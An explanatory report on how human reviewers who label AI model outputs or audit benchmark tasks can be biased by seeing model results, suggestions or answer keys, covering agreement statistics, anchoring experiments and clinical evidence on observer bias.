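# Independence and blinding of human reviewers who label AI model outputs

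## What makes a label independent, and what can a reviewer be exposed to?

Companies and researchers who build or test AI systems depend on human reviewers to label model outputs (correct, unsafe, made up) or test items (sound, broken). Reviewers often learn something beforehand that could sway their labels, such as whether the model passed. Blinding means keeping such information from them. Medical researchers do the same when they have radiologists read a scan without knowing the final diagnosis.

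Suppose three software engineers must decide whether a coding task is broken. The task consists of a written request and a set of hidden tests, and it is broken if the tests reject solutions that do what the request asks. Two of the engineers read the request, the tests and the reference solution. One votes "broken" and the other votes "sound". The third reads the same material, but she has already seen that every model failed the task. She casts the deciding vote for "broken". She may be right, because failure by every model is evidence of a broken task. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions, recommends sending a question back to experts when accuracy is unusually low across models. But every model might also fail a sound task that is very hard, and nobody can now tell whether her vote rests on the tests or on the models' failures.

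### Why evaluators ask people, and why they ask several

Some outputs have no automatic test. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two computer-science graduate students rated how well AI agents explained the role of components inside a neural network, and their ratings counted toward the agents' scores.

When a program or a second model does the scoring, people check its scores. For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on multi-stage analytical work, three experts reviewed 30 checkpoints blind. At six checkpoints, the automatic scorer had marked the agent wrong, but at least two experts found the agent's conduct acceptable.

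People also look for faulty test items. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard coding benchmark, contains 500 problems that experts selected from 1,699 in a 2024 review, with three experts reading each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500 that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731. Faulty tasks distort scores because a model looks weaker than it is when it fails a broken task and stronger when it passes one with lax tests.

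Asking several people guards against individual error if their mistakes are unrelated. If three engineers each have an independent 80% chance of labeling a task correctly, their majority label is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But if two of them follow the same hint, the majority label is right exactly as often as the hint is.

A reviewer is exposed when they see a model outcome, an automated check's result, an answer key or another reviewer's label before fixing their own. A label is blind if the reviewer fixes it before any exposure on that item, and exposed if they give or change it afterwards. An independent consensus is the majority or unanimous label computed only from the blind labels of reviewers who did not confer. The two blind labels in the opening case disagree, so that case has no independent consensus, regardless of the result of the three-way vote.

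"Consensus" often means something looser. In *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, a task reaches consensus when every assigned reviewer has accepted its reference answer, after as many rounds of discussion, repair and rechecking as that takes. This is a sensible way to fix a task, but because a task is released only once its reviewers are unanimous, their unanimity is weak evidence of how far they agreed on their own. Adjudication, a later decision that settles a disagreement, likewise produces a reference label without adding an independent vote. Evaluators treat the reference label as correct when they score a model or a grader.

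### Independent of what?

Evaluators use the word "independent" for at least three separate things, and a set of labels can have one without the others.

A reviewer can be independent of the other reviewers. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a hired group and an internal group each labelled the whole benchmark, and neither could see the other's labels. Having several reviewers does not by itself make their labels independent. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, used three experts in an escalation process, which it distinguishes from three independent annotations of each record; the team separately collected pairs of independent judgments on 760 records. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports high agreement between two rounds of judgments on 50 tasks, both made by the benchmark's author. The paper rightly calls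 this a test–retest measurement, since it shows how stable one person's labelling is, not what a second person would decide. In the same project's released records, a reviewer field reads "independent review pass", but that pass was automated and directed by the author.

A reviewer can also be independent of the system being judged, meaning that the reviewer did not work on it, does not know how it scored, and does not know which of several systems produced the output. When *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work, audited its automatic judges, it excluded anyone who had written those judges or adapted the sampled tasks. Smaller projects cannot always do this. One of the two annotators in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) was the first author of the submission under test, and the project hid from that annotator which system had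 produced each item. Such blinding keeps reviewers with a stake in the result from knowing which outputs to favor, but they can still act on that stake if they guess which system produced an output.

Labels can also depend on the process that selected the items. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each. They formed a judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they used the pipeline's analysis or the model's transcript, so their first judgments did not depend on the pipeline's reasoning about any given task. But every task they reviewed had been flagged, and OpenAI does not report whether the engineers knew this. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the most common human label for any flagged task. That result could come from a very good filter or from reviewers who expected to find faults,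 and the campaign included no unflagged tasks that could separate the two explanations. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of an automatic detector of agent behaviour, gave its annotators 30 flagged and 30 unflagged events, shuffled and with the flags hidden.

### The kinds of exposure

Each of the following could push a label, and they push in different ways. How far they do so is an empirical matter.

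- A pass or fail result suggests a verdict on the item. If all models fail, the task looks broken; if most pass, it looks sound. The second inference is no safer than the first, because tests that check too little let wrong solutions through. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit the engineers chose low test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% from the agent pipeline.
- The model's answer or transcript suggests a reading. Where a request is ambiguous, a fluent solution commits to one interpretation, and a reviewer who has followed it may not look for another.
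- A category from an automated pre-check (a program or model that classifies items before people review them) suggests both where to look and what to call the thing found there. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), maintenance engineers at GE sorted a text classifier's errors with the narrative, the existing label and the classifier's prediction all in front of them, and the paper concedes that anchoring on the model's reading "cannot be excluded". The hint can also sit in the answer menu. For some of the material in *GEB-Bench* (2026), a test of recognising abstract patterns, reviewers by default chose among four options, and the shortlist gave priority to labels that the evaluated models had picked.
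- The answer key changes the question. Without it the reviewer has to work out what is right; with it, the reviewer only has to decide whether the given answer is defensible, which is a much easier test to pass. *DataSpace* therefore had reviewers solve each task and lock their answer before any comparison appeared.
- Another reviewer's label suggests that the matter is settled, the more so if the colleague is senior.
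- The identity of the author brings in reputation: a reviewer may forgive in a leading model what they would mark down in a small one. Names are only the most obvious clue. *K-Bench* (2026), where the judges are themselves AI models, also withheld the cost per token, since that figure gives away the vendor, and acknowledged that writing style stays visible.
- Knowledge that someone or something flagged the item suggests that there is a fault to find, without saying which. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) concerns the step at which an AI agent's run goes wrong. Its annotation set mixed ten successful runs with 30 failed ones, so a run's presence in the set did not prove that it had failed. The human annotator reported a mistake in one of the ten and none in seven of the 30.

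### Hints about one item, facts about all of them, and evidence

A reviewer who hears "a filter flagged everything in this batch" has learned a fact that applies equally to every task. This may lower their threshold for calling a task broken and so raise the share of "broken" labels, but it can't help them tell one task from another. A mark beside task 17 that reads "all models failed" applies only to that task. Two reviewers who both see such marks will tend to shift the same labels in the same direction, so their agreement can rise without either of them reading more closely. Filter flags also give task-specific information when only some tasks in a batch are flagged and reviewers can see which ones.

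Reviewers sometimes have to know general facts about the cases they label. One of the reviews by Liu and colleagues asked people to sort failures into categories, so its reviewers knew that each case involved a failed check. They did not see the category assigned by the automatic classification. They also did not have to accept that the check had found a real error, because they could answer that it had not, or that the evidence did not settle the question.

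The output under judgment is not an exposure, because reviewers need to see whatever they are asked to judge and whatever they must judge it against. Whether the answer key is an exposure therefore depends on the question. When Liu and colleagues had people re-score agents' files to check the automatic judges, the raters did not see the reference solution, the automatic score, or file names that could reveal which configuration had produced the work. The exception was tasks that asked for an exact recreation of a given document, where the reference rendering was part of the requirement. When people reviewed the tasks themselves, they saw the reference answer because it was one of the things under review. Similarly, the two graduate students in the interpretability study saw the true role of each component, since they had to say whether the agent's description matched it, but the interface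 hid the models' identities behind randomised labels such as "Agent A".

Other cases are less clear. An engineer deciding whether hidden tests demand too much benefits from seeing the reference solution, because it shows the approach the tests were based on. But reading the solution also makes that approach seem obvious, so the engineer is more likely to conclude that any competent programmer would have guessed what the tests require.

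Giving reviewers too little information can also distort results. According to the EQUATOR Network's *Information available to performers or readers of the index test*, part of the STARD guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, extra information can produce "artificially high agreement" between a test and the standard it is compared with, while too little can make the test look worse than it is. STARD doesn't recommend for or against blinding, but it asks researchers to report who had access to what. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tests AI agents on synthetic patient charts, may illustrate the effect of too little information. In the first stage, its two reviewers worked without model outputs, reference answers or the detailed classification policy. Neither ever selected a certain type of record that the reference counted as necessary, so their agreement with the reference on the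 full set of supporting records was 0 out of 24. The missing policy is a plausible cause, and sharing it would not have revealed the answer to any individual case, because it applies to all cases alike.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same label. Imagine that two engineers each label the same 100 tasks:

| | B: broken | B: sound | Total |
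|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: sound | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 tasks, or 85%. Some of that would happen anyway. If A called 30% of tasks broken at random and B 25%, both would say "broken" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of tasks and both would say "sound" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, which makes 60% by chance. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

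kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Now suppose nearly all the tasks are sound. Both engineers label one task "broken" and 84 "sound", A alone labels seven "broken", and B alone labels eight "broken". Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance alone would produce about 84.4%, so kappa drops to roughly 0.04.

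Published figures show the same spread. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators who didn't know which arm of a language model experiment they were reading agreed on 84% of two-way labels. Kappa was 0.68, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the annotators judged whether the model had silently replaced a faulty value and agreed on 24 of 42 events (57%), with a kappa of only 0.17. Where almost all labels had the same value, the paper omitted kappa because it would be undefined or uninformative. Kappa is hard to interpret without raw agreement and the label counts, and so is raw agreement on its own.

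Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two reviewers. Its observed term is the average agreement over pairs of reviewers, not the rate of unanimity. The three experts in *DMAIC-Bench* were unanimous on 87% of one kind of judgment (Fleiss' kappa 0.81) and on 70% of another (0.62). Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used when reviewers each cover a different subset of items, and with ordered scales, on which "satisfied" is closer to "partially satisfied" than to "not satisfied". *AURA-Eval* (2026), which assesses how AI agents handle risk, had three people label each item without seeing the model judges' labels. All three agreed on 165 items, two agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11. When two of three reviewers agree, one of the three pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement is (165 + 67/3) / 243 = 0.771. The paper reports this figure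 and an alpha of 0.742.

These statistics all measure consistency, and reviewers can be consistent but wrong. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, the two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.17 on 90 items, while two leading AI models from different vendors reached 0.60 on the same items. The models agreed only weakly with either human, so their higher kappa is no reason to treat their labels as correct.

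## How far do labels move when reviewers see a model's suggestion?

Reviewers who see a model's labels before choosing their own agree with the model much more often than reviewers who don't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the gap in a preregistered experiment with crowdworkers. Of the labels GPT-4 proposed, 40% matched what a majority of workers chose when they couldn't see the proposals, and between 81% and 87% matched when they could. Smaller studies with trained students and policy experts mostly found a shift in the same direction. But the size of the shift varies a lot between tasks and between people, and moving toward the model doesn't always make the labels less accurate.

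### An experiment with 350 crowdworkers

Schroeder and her colleagues took 200 excerpts from each of two sets of recorded small-group conversations. The New York set was about vaccine decisions and community help during the Covid pandemic, and the Boston set was about problems in marginalised communities. Five people read each excerpt and ticked every theme that applied. The New York list had 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" as a factor in a health decision, or "Mistrust or Skepticism" about the vaccine.

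For the New York excerpts there were four main groups:

- The control group saw the excerpt and the list of themes, with no suggestions.
- A second group also saw a line under the excerpt that began "Suggested tags", followed by GPT-4's labels.
- A third group saw the same line with the words "from AI" added.
- A fourth group found GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form.

Another New York group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The Boston excerpts had one control group and one group that saw text suggestions from GPT-4. Each person took part in only one group. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are outdated, but the workers' response to their suggestions is still relevant.

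The published paper reports 350 annotators, which matches the design, since seven groups of 1,000 labelled excerpts at 20 excerpts per person require 350 people. The preprint by Schroeder and colleagues, the source of the detailed figures given here, reports 410 annotators and "over 7,000" annotations, while the published abstract gives 7,000.

To measure uptake, the researchers took the labels that the model had proposed for each New York excerpt and computed the share that the human reviewers also gave. They did this at three thresholds:

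| Reviewers who had to give the label | Blind | GPT-4's labels shown (range over three formats) | Llama's labels shown as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The "blind" column compares the control group with GPT-4's labels, so it is not a baseline for Llama.

The reviewers were still reading the excerpts when they saw suggestions. The researchers mixed in check questions on which nearly everyone in a trial run had agreed, and the failure rate (11.6% overall) did not change significantly when suggestions were present. Reviewers also resisted some labels far more than others. But suggestions are least likely to mislead reviewers on check questions with obvious answers. The labels shifted on excerpts with several plausible readings. In the trial run, agreement among unassisted workers had been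 low to medium, depending on the label.

The low blind figure has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have suggested many labels that didn't belong, and the exposed reviewers accepted them. Or blind reviewers, working with 20 checkboxes and a paragraph of rambling speech, may have missed themes that were easier to notice with the suggestions. Reviewers do miss things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, human annotators overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a model then identified as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. Schroeder's experiment can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because its only reference label is the blind majority.

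### The model's score rises without any change in the model

If these labels were used to measure how well GPT-4 does the task, it would score much higher against reviewers who had seen its suggestions than against blind reviewers. The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the reference with the share of the reference's labels that the model found. GPT-4's F1, averaged over the 20 themes, was 0.47 against the blind majority labels for New York and 0.79 against the labels of reviewers who had seen its text suggestions. Llama's F1 also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against reviewers who had seen Llama's suggestions, though neither model's labels changed between comparisons.

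The increase varied widely between themes. When reviewers saw GPT-4's suggestions, its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support" and from 0.28 to 0.82 for "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of a post-pandemic future. For "Reflections on the conversation" it rose only from 0.13 to 0.40, so reviewers still disagreed with GPT-4 a good deal after seeing its suggestions. The inflation was largest on some of the themes where people and the model had initially understood the label differently, which are also the themes an evaluator would most want to know about.

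The shift also changes the conclusions someone would draw from the conversations. When reviewers worked without GPT-4's suggestions, majorities found only four New York excerpts in which a speaker mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list. When reviewers saw the suggestions, majorities found 19, enough to tie for second place. A health department reading the second set of labels would think that appeals to evidence mattered much more to these communities.

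An older experiment on grammar found the same inflation. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) worked with parsers, programs that mark each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the kind of dependency. At the time, linguists often built reference data by having people correct a parser's output. Five trained students took turns in four roles on 360 sentences from English learners' essays. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, a second corrected that analysis, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students correcting an analysis did not know its source.

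This produced three reference versions of the same sentences. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and its type right:

| Reference version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of a student's analysis | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Correction of Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Correction of RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers are level when scored against the human reference. Each beats the other by three or four points when the reference was made from its own output, so an evaluator could get either ranking by choosing which parser's output to show the reviewers. Each parser also scores higher against a reference made from the other's output than against the human one, because the two parsers made some of the same choices and reviewers who let those choices stand raised both parsers' scores.

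Suggestions from another vendor's model may favour the model under test, even when that model plays no part in the labelling. In Schroeder's data, Llama had an F1 of 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct, well above what either model scored against labels from people who had not seen a model's suggestion. Reviewers who follow GPT-4 would therefore probably raise Llama's score too.

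Unlike Schroeder, Berzak and colleagues also tested which labels were better. For every sentence, the fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources. The judges preferred the human-based version over the Turbo-based one in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the kind of label, and over the RBG-based one in 57% to 61%. They preferred the human alternative 74% to 85% of the time where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers made, but only 52% to 58% of the time where both parsers had made it. The reviewers had done harm mostly by approving mistakes that only one parser made.

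The "human" reference wasn't blind by the definition used here, which complicates the comparison. The second student saw the first student's analysis before correcting it, and the two agreed on about 95% of words. Some of that agreement must come from anchoring on the first student's analysis, but how much can't be determined from this design.

### Display, disclosure and time

Telling reviewers that a suggestion came from a machine made little difference in Schroeder's experiment. The share of GPT-4's labels that won a majority stayed between 81% and 87% across the formats, including the one marked "from AI", and workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful in every format. Some workers may have guessed the source of the unmarked suggestions, which would shrink any difference. Reviewers who are told the source also still see the suggestion, so it can still influence their labels.

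Format seems to matter more for unanimity. When GPT-4's labels were already highlighted in the answer form, the five reviewers unanimously chose 38% of them, compared with 8% for blind reviewers. The other GPT-4 groups saw the same labels as text. A team that treats a unanimous vote as its strongest evidence would have had far more of it just by changing the form.

The suggestions didn't save time either, as far as the experiment can show. Blind reviewers of New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per item. Reviewers averaged 66 seconds with highlighted labels, 78 with GPT-4's text suggestions (79 when the tags carried the AI notice), and 91 with Llama's text suggestions. In Boston, the times were 72 seconds blind and 84 with suggestions. These gaps overstate how much the suggestions slowed reviewers, because every assisted group also answered a question about how helpful the suggestions were.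 That question doesn't affect comparisons among the assisted groups, where reviewers with highlighted labels were about 12 seconds faster than those with GPT-4's text suggestions.

In the New York groups, reviewers who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of both the task and the community. Confidence rose along with agreement with the model in this experiment, so it is a poor sign that a reviewer has kept their own view.

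### The same people, with and without suggestions

Schroeder and her colleagues compared labels from different people, and they say crowdworkers may be unusually easy to sway. Two other studies compared labels given by the same person, and one of them used experts, whom many evaluators expect to be harder to sway.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, recruited four specialists in international policy to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript without help and a different one with GPT-4's topics already marked, and every transcript got one expert of each kind. A transcript averaged 44 paragraphs, and each paragraph could take several of 20 topics. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them (the paper writes these as percentages). The individual results are more informative:

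| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, blind | Kappa with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Words per minute, blind | Words per minute, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | excluded | excluded |

All four experts moved toward the model, the third only slightly and the fourth a great deal. The fourth was also interrupted throughout, so Choi and colleagues left that person's speed out of their average. Without the fourth expert, average agreement with the model rises from 0.49 to 0.67, an increase of 0.18 rather than 0.28. The paper reports a very small p-value for the overall difference, but that value comes from treating the 176 paragraphs as the sample when there were only four experts.

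The third expert worked almost four times as fast with suggestions, but their labels ended up only slightly closer to GPT-4's, so the speeds can't be explained simply by experts accepting suggestions to finish sooner. This expert may have agreed with the model fairly often even without suggestions, or the second transcript may have been easier. We can't tell which, because each person labeled only one transcript in each condition.

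In an earlier stage of the same project, the experts drew up the list of topics. The two who worked without the model found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The two who received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 found 14 and 12, which they merged into a list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom added their own. Each expert read a different interview, so some of the gap could come from the interviews themselves. But when all four agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five had no counterpart in the model's list, including policing and surveillance, which the experts "adamantly defended". A model's suggestions can therefore affect which labels exist as well as which label a reviewer picks, and comparing the labels later would not reveal a category that nobody thought to include.

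*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites three older studies in which expert annotators showed no measurable bias from suggestions. Choi's result is a reason to doubt that expertise is enough to prevent bias, but a study of four people on an open-ended task can't overturn the earlier work. Choi also didn't have novices label the same transcripts for comparison.

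In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same annotators labeled social media comments about the housing market in two rounds. They marked how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things worse or better. In the first round they worked alone, and in the second they corrected a language model's labels on another set of comments. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels and the combinations in which they occurred changed significantly.

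Two things other than the suggestions could have caused this. The second set of comments might have been different, but Francis and colleagues have good evidence against this, because the model's own labels didn't shift in a similar way between the sets. The annotators might also have had more practice, which is harder to rule out when the unassisted round comes first. However, practice didn't improve agreement among the unassisted students in the 2021 German study, whose Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 in their first round and 0.47 in their second.

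### Why do reviewers follow?

Researchers usually call this effect anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that people who start from a given value tend to make final estimates that are too close to it. The term covers several mental processes that could affect a reviewer, and these need different remedies.

Reviewers may defer to the machine because they think it knows better, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Berzak's students moved their labels toward the parsers' output without knowing a parser was involved. Reviewers may also want to save effort. The times in Schroeder's experiment show little sign of that, though the extra question makes them hard to interpret.

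A third possibility is that a suggestion changes the question the reviewer answers. Beck, Lee and colleagues describe reviewers first asking whether the suggested label is right, and considering other labels only if it isn't. If two labels are both defensible, a blind reviewer might choose either one, but a reviewer who sees one of them suggested has no reason to consider the other. This fits Schroeder's results well, since labels moved on excerpts with several plausible readings but not on the easy check questions. If this explanation is right, asking reviewers to be more careful would have limited value, because someone can check a suggestion carefully, correctly find it defensible, and still give a label they would not have chosen alone.

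Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested some of these ideas on 2,784 crowdworkers. (The two lead authors named Beck are different people.) Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a claim about what a figure was "according to the AI", and decided whether the claim was correct. There was no AI. The researchers had written the claims themselves so that they could control the errors. They varied three things at random:

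- The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. This made no meaningful difference either.
- Half had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a claim. These people rejected fewer claims, so they let more wrong ones through but also spoiled fewer correct ones.

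The paper's abstract and results section don't quite match on that last result. The emphasis in the abstract is on workers accepting more incorrect suggestions. In the results, a direct comparison shows slightly higher accuracy when corrections were compulsory (68% against 66%), and the regression shows no difference in accuracy. The safest reading is that extra work made people more likely to leave a claim alone, whether it was right or wrong. Evaluators can create the same asymmetry by accident. For example, a form that requires a written explanation for "broken" but only one click for "sound" pushes reviewers toward "sound".

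The null result on early errors is a little surprising, because seeing a system fail three times in a row might be expected to reduce people's trust in it, and seeing it succeed three times to make them less careful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest that workers either came with firm views about AI or judged each table afresh. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through, and sceptics were more accurate overall. But fewer than half the participants had taken the survey, and attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics might explain their accuracy.

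The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of the claims with garbled digits and about 77% of those that took a real figure from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions at the bottom of the screen. In one table, the claim was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion, so some of these people would have made the same mistakes unaided. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who relies on human review to catch a strong model's errors, because a strong model rarely garbles digits and its errors are more likely to be conceptual.

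### When the suggestions are good, and a near-null result

In the 2021 study, Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to decide whether German tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned the government's Covid measures, or had nothing to do with them. Seven students worked alone. Seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The last seven saw suggestions from a model that the researchers kept retraining on each student's labels. One student in this last group accepted nearly every suggestion in under a second per tweet, and the researchers removed those labels.

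With suggestions, the students' labels moved toward the model's, became more accurate, and agreed more with each other. On 60 tweets with expert labels, the unassisted students were right 71% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48. They were right 91% of the time with fixed suggestions (kappa 0.78) and 83% of the time with suggestions from the retrained models (kappa 0.65).

But the 60 test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, which inflated the accuracy of its suggestions. They matched the expert label on 94% to 97% of the test tweets, whereas the model's accuracy was 68% on expert-labelled tweets held out from training. A student who accepted every suggestion would have done very well on the test but would have been wrong on about a third of new tweets.

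The students accepted 68% to 73% of suggestions, and the rate stayed flat from the first round to the second, which the researchers read as a sign that the students remained critical. That's plausible, and many of their corrections were sensible. The model kept suggesting "comment" for tweets that had nothing to do with policy, such as one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, and the students with fixed suggestions changed 99 of these to "unrelated". Even so, they labeled fewer tweets unrelated than unassisted students did (33% versus 40%) and more as comments (42% versus 35%), in line with the model's tendency to suggest "comment". Their mix was also closer to that of the experts' own 200 tweets (27% unrelated and 45% comments), so the shift may have been an improvement. With seven students in a group, some of the difference may also be personal style.

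Of recent studies, one on video comes closest to a null result. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers divide footage into events and mark each as normal or abnormal. Each person labeled five videos with a model's proposed segments on the timeline and five without. Assistance cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another. Practice can't explain these differences, because half the group started with the assisted videos. But in a later account of the pilot, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez and colleagues report that assisted and unassisted labels matched a human consensus equally well, scoring about 0.64 in both conditions on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

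This is weaker evidence that the suggestions were harmless than it sounds. According to the 2025 paper, the consensus for each video came from six people, three of whom had seen the model's segments. If the suggestions moved those three people's labels toward the model's, they also moved the consensus, and the assisted labels would still match it. Comparing the labels with a consensus from only the three blind annotators would have been a fairer test. The suggestions were also mostly about where an event begins and ends, and the volunteers had to watch each whole video before marking it.

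The time saved here contrasts with Schroeder's result, probably because drawing segment boundaries by hand is slow and copying a suggested one is faster, while ticking a box is quick with or without a suggestion. When reviewers only have to tick a box, an evaluator who shows them the model's label first may bias them without saving time.

### Suggested labels are not the only exposure

In all of these experiments, reviewers saw a proposed answer in the same form they had to give: a theme, a topic, a figure, or a segment on a timeline. None of the experiments tested what happens when reviewers see a pass or fail result or an answer key before labeling.

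Seeing a pass or fail result could move reviewers' labels less or more than seeing a suggested label. The effect might be weaker because reviewers can't copy the result directly as their label. It might be stronger because a failure is a fact about the task rather than an opinion, so reviewers may feel more justified in using it. A failure also doesn't show whether the task is broken or just hard, so two reviewers who see the same result could move in opposite directions. Seeing the result would then lower their agreement, whereas suggested labels raised agreement on housing comments and tweets.

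The suggestions also came with little or no explanation. Schroeder's crowdworkers saw tags, Choi's experts saw topic names on highlighted passages, and the emissions study showed a number. A current model that flags a faulty test item can add a fluent explanation of what is wrong with it. The explanation gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also make the suggestion more persuasive. None of these studies varied the reviewers' expertise while holding the material constant, so we can't directly compare the policy experts with the crowdworkers.

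Finally, most of the tasks required interpretation, which left room for a suggestion to sway the reviewer. An engineer can often run code to find out whether a hidden test rejects a valid solution, and so has less need of a suggestion. But many disputes over test items depend on wording, such as whether a request implied a particular function name or error message. An engineer who must decide whether "any competent programmer" would have guessed that name or message is in much the same position as a crowdworker deciding whether a speaker was expressing mistrust.

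## What changes when the same material is judged both blind and not blind?

In some clinical trials, two people assess the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. Because the patients are the same, comparing the two sets of assessments gives an estimate of how much that knowledge changed the trial's result. Knowing the treatment is more like knowing which of two models wrote a response than like seeing the suggested labels in the randomised experiments above, because it doesn't give the assessor a ready-made answer.

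Assessors who knew which treatment was given made it look better, on average by about a third on the scale that most of these trials used. Researchers have also relabelled two AI evaluations blind, and both times the blind labels were less favourable to the model than the earlier ones. But the labellers and the procedure also changed, and in one case a change in a labelling rule accounts for most of the difference.

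### Two assessors for the same patients

Imagine a trial with 100 treated patients and 100 controls, in which the assessors decide who has failed to improve:

| Assessor | Treated, not improved | Controls, not improved | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Knows the treatment | 12 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 0.46 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a bad outcome with treatment (15 to 85 for the blinded assessor) by the odds without it (20 to 80). The further it falls below 1, the better the treatment looks. The second assessor judged three treated patients more leniently and three controls more harshly. Dividing the second assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.65, so the second assessor exaggerated the effect by 35%.

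Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, pooled this ratio over 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient was functioning. Non-blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96 for the pooled ratio, as reported in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, which combines several such reviews. The average exaggeration could therefore be as small as 4% or as large as 57%.

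Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated what share of patients in each trial they would have to reclassify to remove this bias. The median was 3%, the same as in the invented example (six of 200 patients). The two assessors disagreed far more often than that. In the 12 trials with data, they agreed on a median of 78% of assessments. Disagreements bias the result only when they lean toward one group, so most of these must have roughly cancelled out, with one assessor harsher on some treated patients and on about as many controls.

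The control group also protects the comparison from differences between the two assessors, such as one being stricter than the other. A strict assessor is strict with treated patients and controls alike, so most of the strictness cancels out when the groups are compared. Any difference in how the assessor judged the two groups remains, but a blinded assessor has little opportunity to judge them differently.

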